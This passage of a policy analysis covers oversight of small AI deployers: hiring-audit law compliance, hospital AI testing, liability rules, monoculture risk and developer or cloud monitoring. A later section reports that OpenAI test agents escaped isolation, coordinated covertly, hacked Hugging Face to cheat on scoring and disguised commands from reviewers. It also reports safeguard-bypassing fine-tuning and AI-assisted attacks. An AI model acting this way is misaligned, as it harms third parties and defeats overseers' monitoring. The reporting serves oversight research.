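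The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help a tenant whom a letting agent's screening software unfairly rejected. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI, including claims against deployers, easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

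When a small deployer causes physical harm, the directive often gives victims someone else to sue. It does little to make the deployer more careful, and because it doesn't require manufacturers to hold insurance, a two-person software company may be no more able to pay than the clinic. Contracts and voluntary insurance don't solve this problem when a deployer has no assets. Compulsory insurance would apply to such a deployer directly, but requiring it of every business that uses a chatbot would be excessive, so a law would have to single out uses that can cause serious harm. It would also need a way to find those deployers. Texas could refuse to renew the licence of any driller without a bond, but most businesses that use AI need no licence to do so.

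## What has happened where rules already bind AI deployers?

New York City has regulated employers' use of AI in hiring since July 2023, but nobody knows which employers use the tools the law covers, so nobody can say how many break it. This is true of large employers as well as small ones. US hospitals provide better evidence that how careful deployers are depends on their resources, since hospitals outside any larger group test their AI much less than those that belong to one. Most other laws that would put detailed duties on deployers have not yet taken effect.

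### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants or employees up for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets out employers' duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The company that sells the tool has no duty to audit it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

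The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software passes 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.4 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, though the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

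A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one is required to have it audited. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and one that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell the city.

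### 18 audits at 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how much an ordinary job seeker could find out about employers' bias audits and notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

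Even these low figures may be too high. The researchers drew their sample at random from a list of 511 employers, including some they had added from an earlier pilot. The pilot had found 14 employers with published audits. If all 14 were on the list, about 11 of them would have been in the sample, leaving only about 7 audits among the other 380 employers, or 2 percent. Some of the 14 may have been on the list even without the pilot, so the figure for a fresh sample is probably between 2 and 5 percent.

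A low rate of publication doesn't reveal the rate of compliance. If only employers covered by the law publish audits, then

share publishing an audit = share using a covered tool × share of those that comply

With 5 percent of employers publishing audits, compliance is perfect if only those employers use a covered tool. If half of all employers use one, nine in ten of those users are breaking the law. The study calls this problem "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had nothing to audit.

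The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Counting audits would not detect this effect of the law. The students would also have missed notices that employers sent only after someone applied.

Some employers may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a bad impact ratio could cost far more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but they don't show whether hiring tools in the city are mostly even-handed by this measure or employers mostly publish the results that make them look good.

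The study shows how hard it is to find AI users of any size who don't disclose that they use it. None of this is evidence that small firms comply less. The law covers large employers too, and the sample leaned towards them, since it came from companies that hire Cornell graduates and the country's 100 top-ranked internship providers. Many of these companies surely have lawyers who know about Local Law 144.

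### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

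A better helpline would have had only a limited effect. Applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know is being used, and an employer that breaks the law may never have sent the notice telling them about it.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data used and how companies posted results. These cases are unproven, and several may involve the same company, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But the department's count is less reliable because it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

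The 32 companies were also unusual in having published audits. Timko and Schmidt note that the department took them from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed such companies. The city and the state were therefore arguing about how well these companies had complied. Neither review provided much evidence about employers that used a covered tool and published nothing, which are more likely to have broken the rules.

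The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely mainly on complaints. But most test calls were misrouted, so it would have seen little evidence even if violations were common. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found.

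Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. More investigators would catch more bad audits, but they would still need a way to find employers that publish nothing. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city has trouble with this even inside its own government, where it relies on agencies to report their own AI tools.

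### Which hospitals test their AI

Hospitals are easier to study because the government already has a list of them. In 2023 the American Hospital Association surveyed them about predictive AI, which estimates, for example, a patient's risk of falling or missing an appointment. Paige Nong and her colleagues analysed 2,425 responses for a January 2025 article in *Health Affairs*. About 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 percent for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Testing was more common at hospitals that had high profit margins, built their own models or belonged to a multi-hospital system.

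Most hospitals seem to check at least some of their models for bias, though news reports took the survey to mean that fewer than half did. ONC, the US government's health technology office, published figures from the same survey showing that 44 percent tested all or most of their models for bias and another 29 percent tested some or a few. By 2024, the share testing all or most of their models had risen from 44 to 57 percent for bias and from 63 to 71 percent for accuracy.

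Hospitals in larger systems made almost all of the gains. The last three columns below show what share of the hospitals using predictive AI tested or monitored all or most of their models.

| Hospitals, 2024 | Use predictive AI | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
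| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested their predictive AI for accuracy rose from 66 to 76 percent among those in health systems and fell from 44 to 41 percent among independent ones. The drop could be due to chance, because only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI. The 35-point gap between the two groups in 2024 is far too large to be due to chance.

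Belonging to a system matters much more than having many beds. A small hospital in a system can presumably use a central team of analysts, while an independent one would have to hire its own. RAND found nearly the reverse for workplace deaths, where small sites run by mid-sized companies were more dangerous. An owner who works on site may readily notice an unguarded machine, but noticing that a model misses too many sick patients takes data and statistical skill. ONC's figures don't adjust for other differences between hospitals. Hospitals that use the leading supplier of electronic health records also test more, so part of the gap may come from the software.

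Independent hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI, so similar shares of independent and system hospitals used it without reporting that they had tested most of it for accuracy. The share was about 22 percent for independent hospitals (37 percent used predictive AI, and 59 percent of those did not report this testing) and 21 percent for system hospitals. Since roughly seven in ten hospitals belong to a system, about two-thirds of the hospitals in this group were system members. If independent hospitals used predictive AI as widely as system hospitals and tested it at the same rate as now, their share would rise from 22 to 51 percent.

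Generative AI is already spreading this way. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 percent of hospitals used it in 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive models but did not routinely test or monitor them, 28 percent had already added generative AI. Hospitals that did all three kinds of checking were as likely to be planning to use it the following year as to be using it already, which suggests that some careful hospitals were waiting before adopting it.

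A year later, 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Critical access hospitals, the smallest and most remote, were less likely than others to use predictive AI but about as likely to use generative AI, after adjustment for other differences. The article doesn't report how many hospitals tested their generative AI tools.

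These surveys are weak evidence about safety because they rely on hospitals' descriptions of their own testing, and in 2024, 21 percent of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for bias. The surveys also didn't cover harm to patients, so they can't show whether hospitals that test more make fewer mistakes. Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong and her colleagues suggested some hospitals skip testing because they think nobody requires it. The gap between hospitals therefore reflects differences in voluntary care more than law-breaking.

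### What is in force in December 2026

Lawmakers have treated small deployers in quite different ways.

| Law | Treatment of small organisations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No exemption | In force since 2023 |
| Illinois, AI in employment | Covers employers with as few as one employee | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Same duties, lower maximum fines | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
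| Colorado, 2024 AI Act | Partial exemption below 50 employees | Replaced before it took effect |
| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | Covers firms above a revenue or data threshold | Starts January 2027 |
| California, frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers only; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York State, RAISE Act | Developers only, above $500 million in revenue | Starts January 2027 |

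The Illinois law bans AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in those decisions. The rules for giving that notice were still unfinished in the summer (Washington Legal Foundation, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Connecticut will require detailed notices from October 2027 but no bias audits.

The EU AI Act's main duties for deployers apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of education. A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for problems and keep logs for at least six months. These duties will bind a ten-person firm as well as a bank, but the maximum fine is lower for small firms. A large company that breaks the deployer rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever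 is higher, while for a small or medium-sized firm the limit is whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000.

Amendments in 2026 extended some of this relief to companies with up to 750 employees. They also delayed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). *Regulating AI Agents*, the same paper, points out that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act, so a firm that lets one work on its accounts may owe few of these duties even after the rules take effect. For now, EU deployers mainly have to avoid banned practices, such as reading employees' emotions at work, and label deepfakes.

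Colorado went furthest in exempting small deployers. Its 2024 law would have excused those with fewer than 50 full-time employees from writing a risk management programme, assessing the system's impact and publishing a statement about it. They would still have had to take reasonable care and tell people about decisions made with AI. To qualify, a firm would have had to use the system as its developer intended and not train it on the firm's own data. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one that starts in January 2027, so the exemption never took effect.

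The laws with the highest thresholds don't cover ordinary deployers such as clinics or letting agents. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act sets its threshold at $500 million in revenue, according to GLACIS, a compliance firm. These thresholds limit regulation to a handful of companies, which is manageable for a small agency, but they leave the use of AI to other laws.

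### Should small deployers be exempt?

The main argument for exemptions is that fixed compliance costs, such as the price of a bias audit, are a heavier burden for small employers, as they are for small truckers. Small employers may then give up a useful tool that their larger rivals keep, so a rule meant to make hiring fairer would also protect big companies from competition. In Texas, a bond requirement that was cheap for large drillers forced hundreds of small ones to close.

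An audit of a small employer's own data is also nearly useless. Suppose a tool is perfectly fair and gives every applicant a 50 percent chance of passing. If 20 men and 20 women apply, chance alone will push the lower group's impact ratio below 0.8 about 46 percent of the time. With 2,000 of each, this almost never happens. New York's guide deals with this by letting several employers share an audit based on their combined data, provided each has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Sharing also spreads the cost, which weakens the case for a full exemption, though a combined audit can miss a tool that works badly at one employer.

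Exempting firms with fewer than 50 employees would relieve a regulator of most of its work, because about 93 percent of the firms that use AI are that small, on the national estimates given earlier. Those firms employ only 18 percent of the workers at firms that use AI. For hiring tools, where the people at risk are applicants and employees, that looks like a reasonable tradeoff.

A headcount limit looks much worse where harm has little to do with how many people a firm employs. A two-person company that screens tenants for thousands of landlords can turn away more people than a factory with 500 workers interviews. AI makes headcount a poorer guide over time, because it is sold as a way for fewer people to do more. A fixed limit also gives a firm with 49 employees a reason not to hire another, or to move its risky work into a smaller company.

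California's privacy rules avoid part of this problem. They cover a business if its revenue exceeds about $27 million or if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. The second test can cover a tiny company that handles many people's data. It still misses a small clinic whose AI omits an allergy from one patient's notes, so for physical harm it seems better to base exemptions on how the AI is used than on any measure of size. Colorado's conditions were a step toward this, since a small firm that retrained its system would have lost the exemption along with the assurance that the developer's tests still applied.

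The EU's AI Act avoids exemptions but caps fines at a lower level for small firms. This is a weakness, because deterring a firm that regulators are unlikely to find takes a larger fine. The lower cap protects small firms from ruin over a single mistake, but it would do little to discourage one that saves €60,000 a year by ignoring the rules.

### Why incident databases can't settle the matter

If small deployers caused more harm for the same amount of AI use, exemptions would be harder to defend. Records of AI incidents might seem to be the place to check. The AI Incident Database usually names the organisation that allegedly deployed the system, so a researcher could look up each one's size and count how many were small. That would show what kinds of harm small deployers have caused, and whether failures at several of them trace back to one supplier. It would not show whether they are more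 dangerous, which depends on

relative rate = (small firms' incidents ÷ their tasks) ÷ (large firms' incidents ÷ their tasks)

Suppose small deployers account for 20 percent of the recorded incidents. The table shows how much the answer depends on two things nobody has measured.

| Small deployers' share of AI tasks | Chance that an incident gets recorded | Small deployers' true rate compared with large ones |
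|---|---|---|
| 10% | Same for both | 2.25 times as high |
| 30% | Same for both | 0.58 times as high |
| 30% | Half as high for small deployers | 1.17 times as high |

The same 20 percent is consistent with small deployers being more than twice as dangerous as large ones or little more than half as dangerous. Disproportionate press coverage of large companies could alone reverse which group appears more dangerous.

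Counts of incidents should eventually improve once the EU's rules for high-risk AI start, because deployers will have to report serious incidents to the system's provider and the authorities, including incidents the press misses. But private companies will not have to register as deployers or report how many tasks they run, so European regulators will still lack the figures they need to calculate an incident rate.

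## Where does the comparison with trucks and aircraft fail?

Truck and plane crashes mostly happen one at a time, and the size of the vehicle limits the damage. Neither is reliably true of AI failures. Thousands of deployers can share one faulty model, a small deployer can cause enormous harm, and some people use AI to do harm on purpose. These differences mostly make small AI deployers harder to oversee than small carriers. The main advantages for a regulator are that it can find a shared fault by testing a few firms, and that AI systems can record far more of their own work than trucks can.

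### One flaw at thousands of deployers

If one small carrier neglects its brakes, other carriers' brakes still work. But AI deployers often depend on the same few suppliers, so a single fault can affect them all. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Goemans, Altman and colleagues warn in *Position* (2026) that if one or a few models become dominant, their subtle flaws will turn up everywhere.

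Suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. The average is 100 failures a year whether the failures are independent or all come from one shared model, but they would be spread very differently over time.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 100 | 100 |
| Failures in a typical year | 80 to 120 | 0 |
| Failures in the worst year of a century | About 125 | 10,000 |
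| Chance of ten years without a failure | Almost zero | 90% |

A regulator can estimate the failure rate quite well after a year if the 10,000 deployers fail independently. But if failures would come from a flaw in one model that they all use, the regulator is in effect observing a single model. It then learns very little from even a clean decade at every deployer, just as it would from a clean record at a one-truck carrier.

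Real deployers fall between these extremes because they give the same model different instructions, data and tools, so a model that passes a test at one firm can still fail at another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console.

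Sharing a model also helps the regulator, because a test at one deployer can expose a flaw in the model they all use. Inspecting a carrier can reveal bad brakes only at that carrier. Suppose each test of a deployer has a 20 percent chance of exposing a flaw in the shared model, independent of the other tests. Testing ten deployers would then expose the flaw 89 percent of the time, and the supplier of a hosted model could fix it for every deployer.

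Aircraft are a closer match to AI than trucks are, because many airlines fly the same type of plane. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. But those crashes were more than four months apart, while software can fail everywhere within an hour. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in about 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. Shared models therefore make oversight easier if someone finds the flaw early, but much harder otherwise.

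### Harm that no single inspection reveals

Monoculture can cause harm even when nothing malfunctions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two employers hiring from the same applicants. If each uses its own reviewer, the second employer may spot a good applicant whom the first underrated. If both use the same algorithm, the second employer hires the next applicant on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the employers can make worse hires overall with the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either reviewer. Each employer may still do best by using it whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to stop.

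When deployers use the same AI model, the same applicants can be wrongly rejected by all of them, even if the average error rate is no higher. Suppose five letting agents each wrongly reject 10 percent of good tenants. If their errors are independent, only one good tenant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If they use the same model and make identical errors, one in ten is. An inspector who visits any one agent will find a 10 percent error rate in both cases. Only someone who compares the same tenants' results across agents would see the difference, and truck inspectors have no comparable task.

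Systems that rely on the same supplier don't always make the same errors. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and his colleagues found that systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. For systems built on the same general-purpose model, the results were mixed and depended on how the builders had adapted it.

Failures can also spread between deployers that use different models. Goemans and colleagues give the example of AI agents in financial markets, where one agent's mistake could set off a chain of reactions by others. A truck crash may close a road, but it rarely causes other carriers' trucks to crash.

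### Small firms with a long reach

A carrier with one truck can crash only one truck at a time, however badly it is run, but the damage an AI deployer can do depends on what its software can reach and how many copies it can run. ISACA's *AI-driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* describes a Chinese-backed group that used Claude for hacking. AI agents carried out 80 to 90 percent of each operation, and people stepped in at only four to six points per intrusion. A state-backed group has more resources than a small firm, but the example shows how little labour each attack now needs.

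When harm has no clear upper limit, rare disasters can matter more than everyday failures. Suppose 100,000 small deployers each cause an average of $500 in ordinary harm a year, for a total of $50 million. If each also has a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss from disasters is $100 million a year, twice the ordinary harm. Yet a disaster would happen only about once a century, so incident records would probably contain none. Small carriers had a limited effect on national accident rates because they did only a small share of the work, but a small share of AI use is little reassurance if one disaster can outweigh all other harm.

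Most small deployers pose no such risk. A florist's chatbot that can't make payments or run commands on other computers will do limited damage however badly it fails. The exceptions are hard to find because headcount indicates how much harm an AI deployer could do much less reliably than fleet size does for a carrier.

An AI inspection also goes out of date faster than a truck inspection, because a deployer can quickly change what its software can reach. A truck changes little in a month, but a deployer can connect its AI agent to a bank account in an afternoon. It can also make an existing model more capable. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by using extra computing power on each task. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight leaves regulators poorly equipped to supervise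 AI agents or intervene in what they do.

### When the operator wants to do harm

Even a careless trucker doesn't want to crash. In aviation, governments inspect airlines to guard against carelessness, and guard against deliberate attacks mainly by screening passengers. AI deployers include both careless firms and people who intend harm, and the second group won't carry out a risk assessment just because a law requires one.

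In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were directing AI agents with software originally designed for security testing. They ran it cheaply on open models or on hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

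Resold access and open models both help attackers hide from suppliers. Resold access appears under the reseller's account, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. These models are good enough to be useful. Lawfare reports that in a safety evaluation, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with closed models released one to two months earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

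Martin does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so the number that suppliers could have stopped with stricter checks on customers is unclear.

The NCSC's account is more reassuring about defence. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, their noisy tools were easy to detect, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. A regulator can therefore reduce the harm by getting potential victims to protect themselves, without having to find the attackers. That is still a lot of work, because the victims may be small firms with no security staff. The NCSC also warned that future tools may be stealthier, and its technology chief for architecture, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

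### What leaves a trace

US trucks display their carrier's registration number and pass weigh stations, where inspectors can stop them. Small AI deployers are much harder to find than small carriers because AI models don't pass through any public checkpoint.

However, once a regulator has found a deployer, it could learn far more about that deployer than a roadside inspection reveals about a carrier. An AI agent's log can include every command the agent ran and the reasoning it wrote before running them, and another AI system can review that log faster than any inspector could. Investigators tried this on a very large scale in the summer of 2026, after a failure at one of the world's biggest AI companies.

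### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the open internet, but they got around both restrictions. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the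 test was scored so that they could cheat.

OpenAI had several warnings. It writes in its technical report that around May 26 an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. An alert on June 27 led staff to similar behaviour in an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI fixed that weakness and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. It did not detect suspicious activity again until July 19, six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing where it came from, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

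At OpenAI, as at ValuJet, someone noticed problems early but nobody did enough about them, despite the company's size and specialist staff. Other large organisations had trouble too. Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found agents in its own tests trying to deceive real people and attack software that others rely on, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026).

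These cases don't show that large deployers are more dangerous than small ones for the same amount of work. Developers run the most capable models and switch off safeguards for some tests to measure what a model can do. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. A small firm renting one of those products could therefore have had more protection than OpenAI gave its own experiment.

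### Can machines review the logs?

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the average was three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 working years to read them all. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing, mostly to have AI agents do the reading.

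That comes to about $300 per transcript. At the same rate, reviewing a 3,000-token customer-service conversation would cost about 30 cents, so checking 1,000 of them at a small deployer would cost $300. A human inspector's visit could easily cost more, although the regulator would still have to obtain the logs to review the conversations.

The quality of the review is a bigger problem than its cost. The AI reviewers missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They sometimes described deceptive behaviour too charitably. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

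The logs weren't fully reliable either. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one of its commands. All the successful cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they might have missed subtler ones. This is a harder problem than truckers falsifying their logbooks, because the system under inspection may be able to alter the evidence and a similar system may be checking it.

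### Did it help that one firm was responsible?

The evidence was much easier to collect because one firm was responsible. OpenAI held the message board and the transcripts, and nine of its researchers answered the investigators' questions in some depth. When the first set of about 285 transcripts proved too narrow, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied a second set of nearly 1,200, which partly overlapped with the first. Wijk and colleagues estimated that the agents in their data produced well over 95 percent of the relevant message-board activity. If the 700 attacking agents had belonged to 700 firms, investigators would have needed 700 sets of logs, and many of those firms might have kept none.

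However, OpenAI also controlled the limits of the inquiry. It set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators stated that the report noted any cut that was important to their conclusions. The investigators also could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

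Trucks and aircraft are easier to oversee in one respect, because the law gives outside investigators power over even the largest operator. The NTSB can legally demand evidence after an air crash, and it publishes its own conclusions even when they criticise the FAA, as they did after the ValuJet crash. METR took no payment apart from free computing, but it acknowledges in its report that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. In a LessWrong discussion of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader refused to call the report independent and asked for access like the NTSB's.

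Concentration may also have made the attack possible. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, many running the same model, and their access to the same software store let them find one another and work together. Hundreds of small firms running separate tests would have been harder to investigate, but their agents would have had fewer chances to cooperate.

### Proliferation or concentration?

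Some people worry that dangerous capabilities will reach too many hands. Suppose five organisations hold a capability and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 0.5 percent. If 50,000 organisations hold it and each is a thousand times less likely to cause a disaster, the chance is about 4.9 percent, nearly ten times higher. Goemans and colleagues add that safeguards built into models work largely because the most powerful closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones, which are harder to make safe.

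Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take the opposite side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments would struggle to stop capabilities from spreading, and that trying would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient by putting most defences in the systems that attackers target. For example, email filters and secure browsers can stop a phishing message whichever model wrote it.

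The calculation above leaves out this concern because it assumes every disaster is equally bad. A failure at one of five dominant suppliers could affect a fifth of all deployers at once, while a failure at one of 50,000 might affect only a few customers. The dispute over the METR inquiry also supports the worry about power, since a company that controls access to its systems can decide what outsiders get to investigate.

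More deployers don't necessarily mean a wider variety of models. If 50,000 firms download the same open-weight model, they share its flaws just as customers of one hosted model do, but no supplier can fix every copy. A less fragile system would need many different models, or strong defences around the few that everyone uses.

The argument for resilience is strongest for ordinary cyberattacks, since the NCSC says good security would prevent nearly all those it has seen. It is weaker for biological weapons, because people can't install a patch against a new disease. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. For capabilities like these, it seems reasonable to put more weight on proliferation, because a government can later allow the release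 of a withheld model, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied.

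## Can duties on AI developers and hosts replace oversight of each deployer?

Duties on AI developers and cloud companies can make thousands of deployers safer at once, but they can't fully replace oversight of deployers. They do little about a firm that sets up a sound model badly or ignores the model's mistakes, and almost nothing about a firm that alters an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. They are still attractive because a dozen or so leading developers are far easier to supervise than hundreds of thousands of deployers.

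### Why certified aircraft still need regulated airlines

In the US and the EU, an aircraft can't fly commercially until a regulator has certified its design. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that anyone who modifies a certified aircraft, for example by adding fuel-saving tips to its wings, needs a supplemental certificate. That certificate covers the effect on the whole aircraft, not just the new part. A big enough redesign needs a new design certificate. US truck makers must also certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards.

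Governments regulate the operators of trucks and aircraft as well as the manufacturers. A truck that leaves the factory with perfect brakes can have dangerous ones two years later, and a well-built truck can still have a driver who works 16 hours. In 1995, the FAA decided that commuter airlines had to follow the large airlines' operating rules, even though their aircraft were already certified.

Training an AI model is roughly like designing an aircraft. Configuring the model, which includes writing its instructions, connecting it to data and tools, or training it further, is more like modifying and maintaining an aircraft, and using the model is like flying one. A developer's tests can't show whether a deployer will give the model the wrong records or whether the deployer's staff will read the answers.

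Unlike Boeing, which doesn't fly its customers' planes, the developer of a hosted model often runs it every time a deployer sends a request. The developer can therefore do some of the work that inspectors do for airlines and truckers.

### What developers can see

Before release, a developer can test what a model can do, including after likely modifications, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Once customers are using the model, software can screen requests and answers, and staff can suspend suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes such a system for its model Fable 5. Before launch, the company, outside groups and the US and UK governments spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate successful attacks. It expects some because it doubts that any developer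 can yet build safeguards that nobody can bypass.

A developer can read a request but usually can't see what happens to the answer. A request to summarise a patient's record looks the same whether a doctor checks the summary or signs it unread. Monitoring by developers is therefore much better at catching a customer who wants help with a cyberattack than one who uses the answers carelessly. It is less effective for small deployers that buy software from a vendor, because the developer may not know who they are, and it doesn't cover those that run open-weight models on their own machines.

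Skilled customers can also get around the checks. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own service to retrain GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, without setting off defences such as inspection of the training data.

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found that commercial providers already had the underlying technology for 15. The ratings don't measure how well these methods would work for a regulator, and they assume a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium skill. Further training can remove controls built into the model, although controls on the host's platform can survive. Ansari treats models that people run locally as a gap in coverage, so the figure of 15 gives little information about them.

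### What cloud companies can see

Most AI developers and many deployers rent computing power, so cloud companies have information about them that no regulator has. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose identity checks modelled on those that banks carry out. Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each processor, so they can calculate roughly how many operations a customer has paid for. When a customer's total neared a set threshold, the company would have to find out who owns and runs the customer, check those details against official registers and ask what the computing was for. It would report high-risk customers to the government and refuse to serve those that the law barred.

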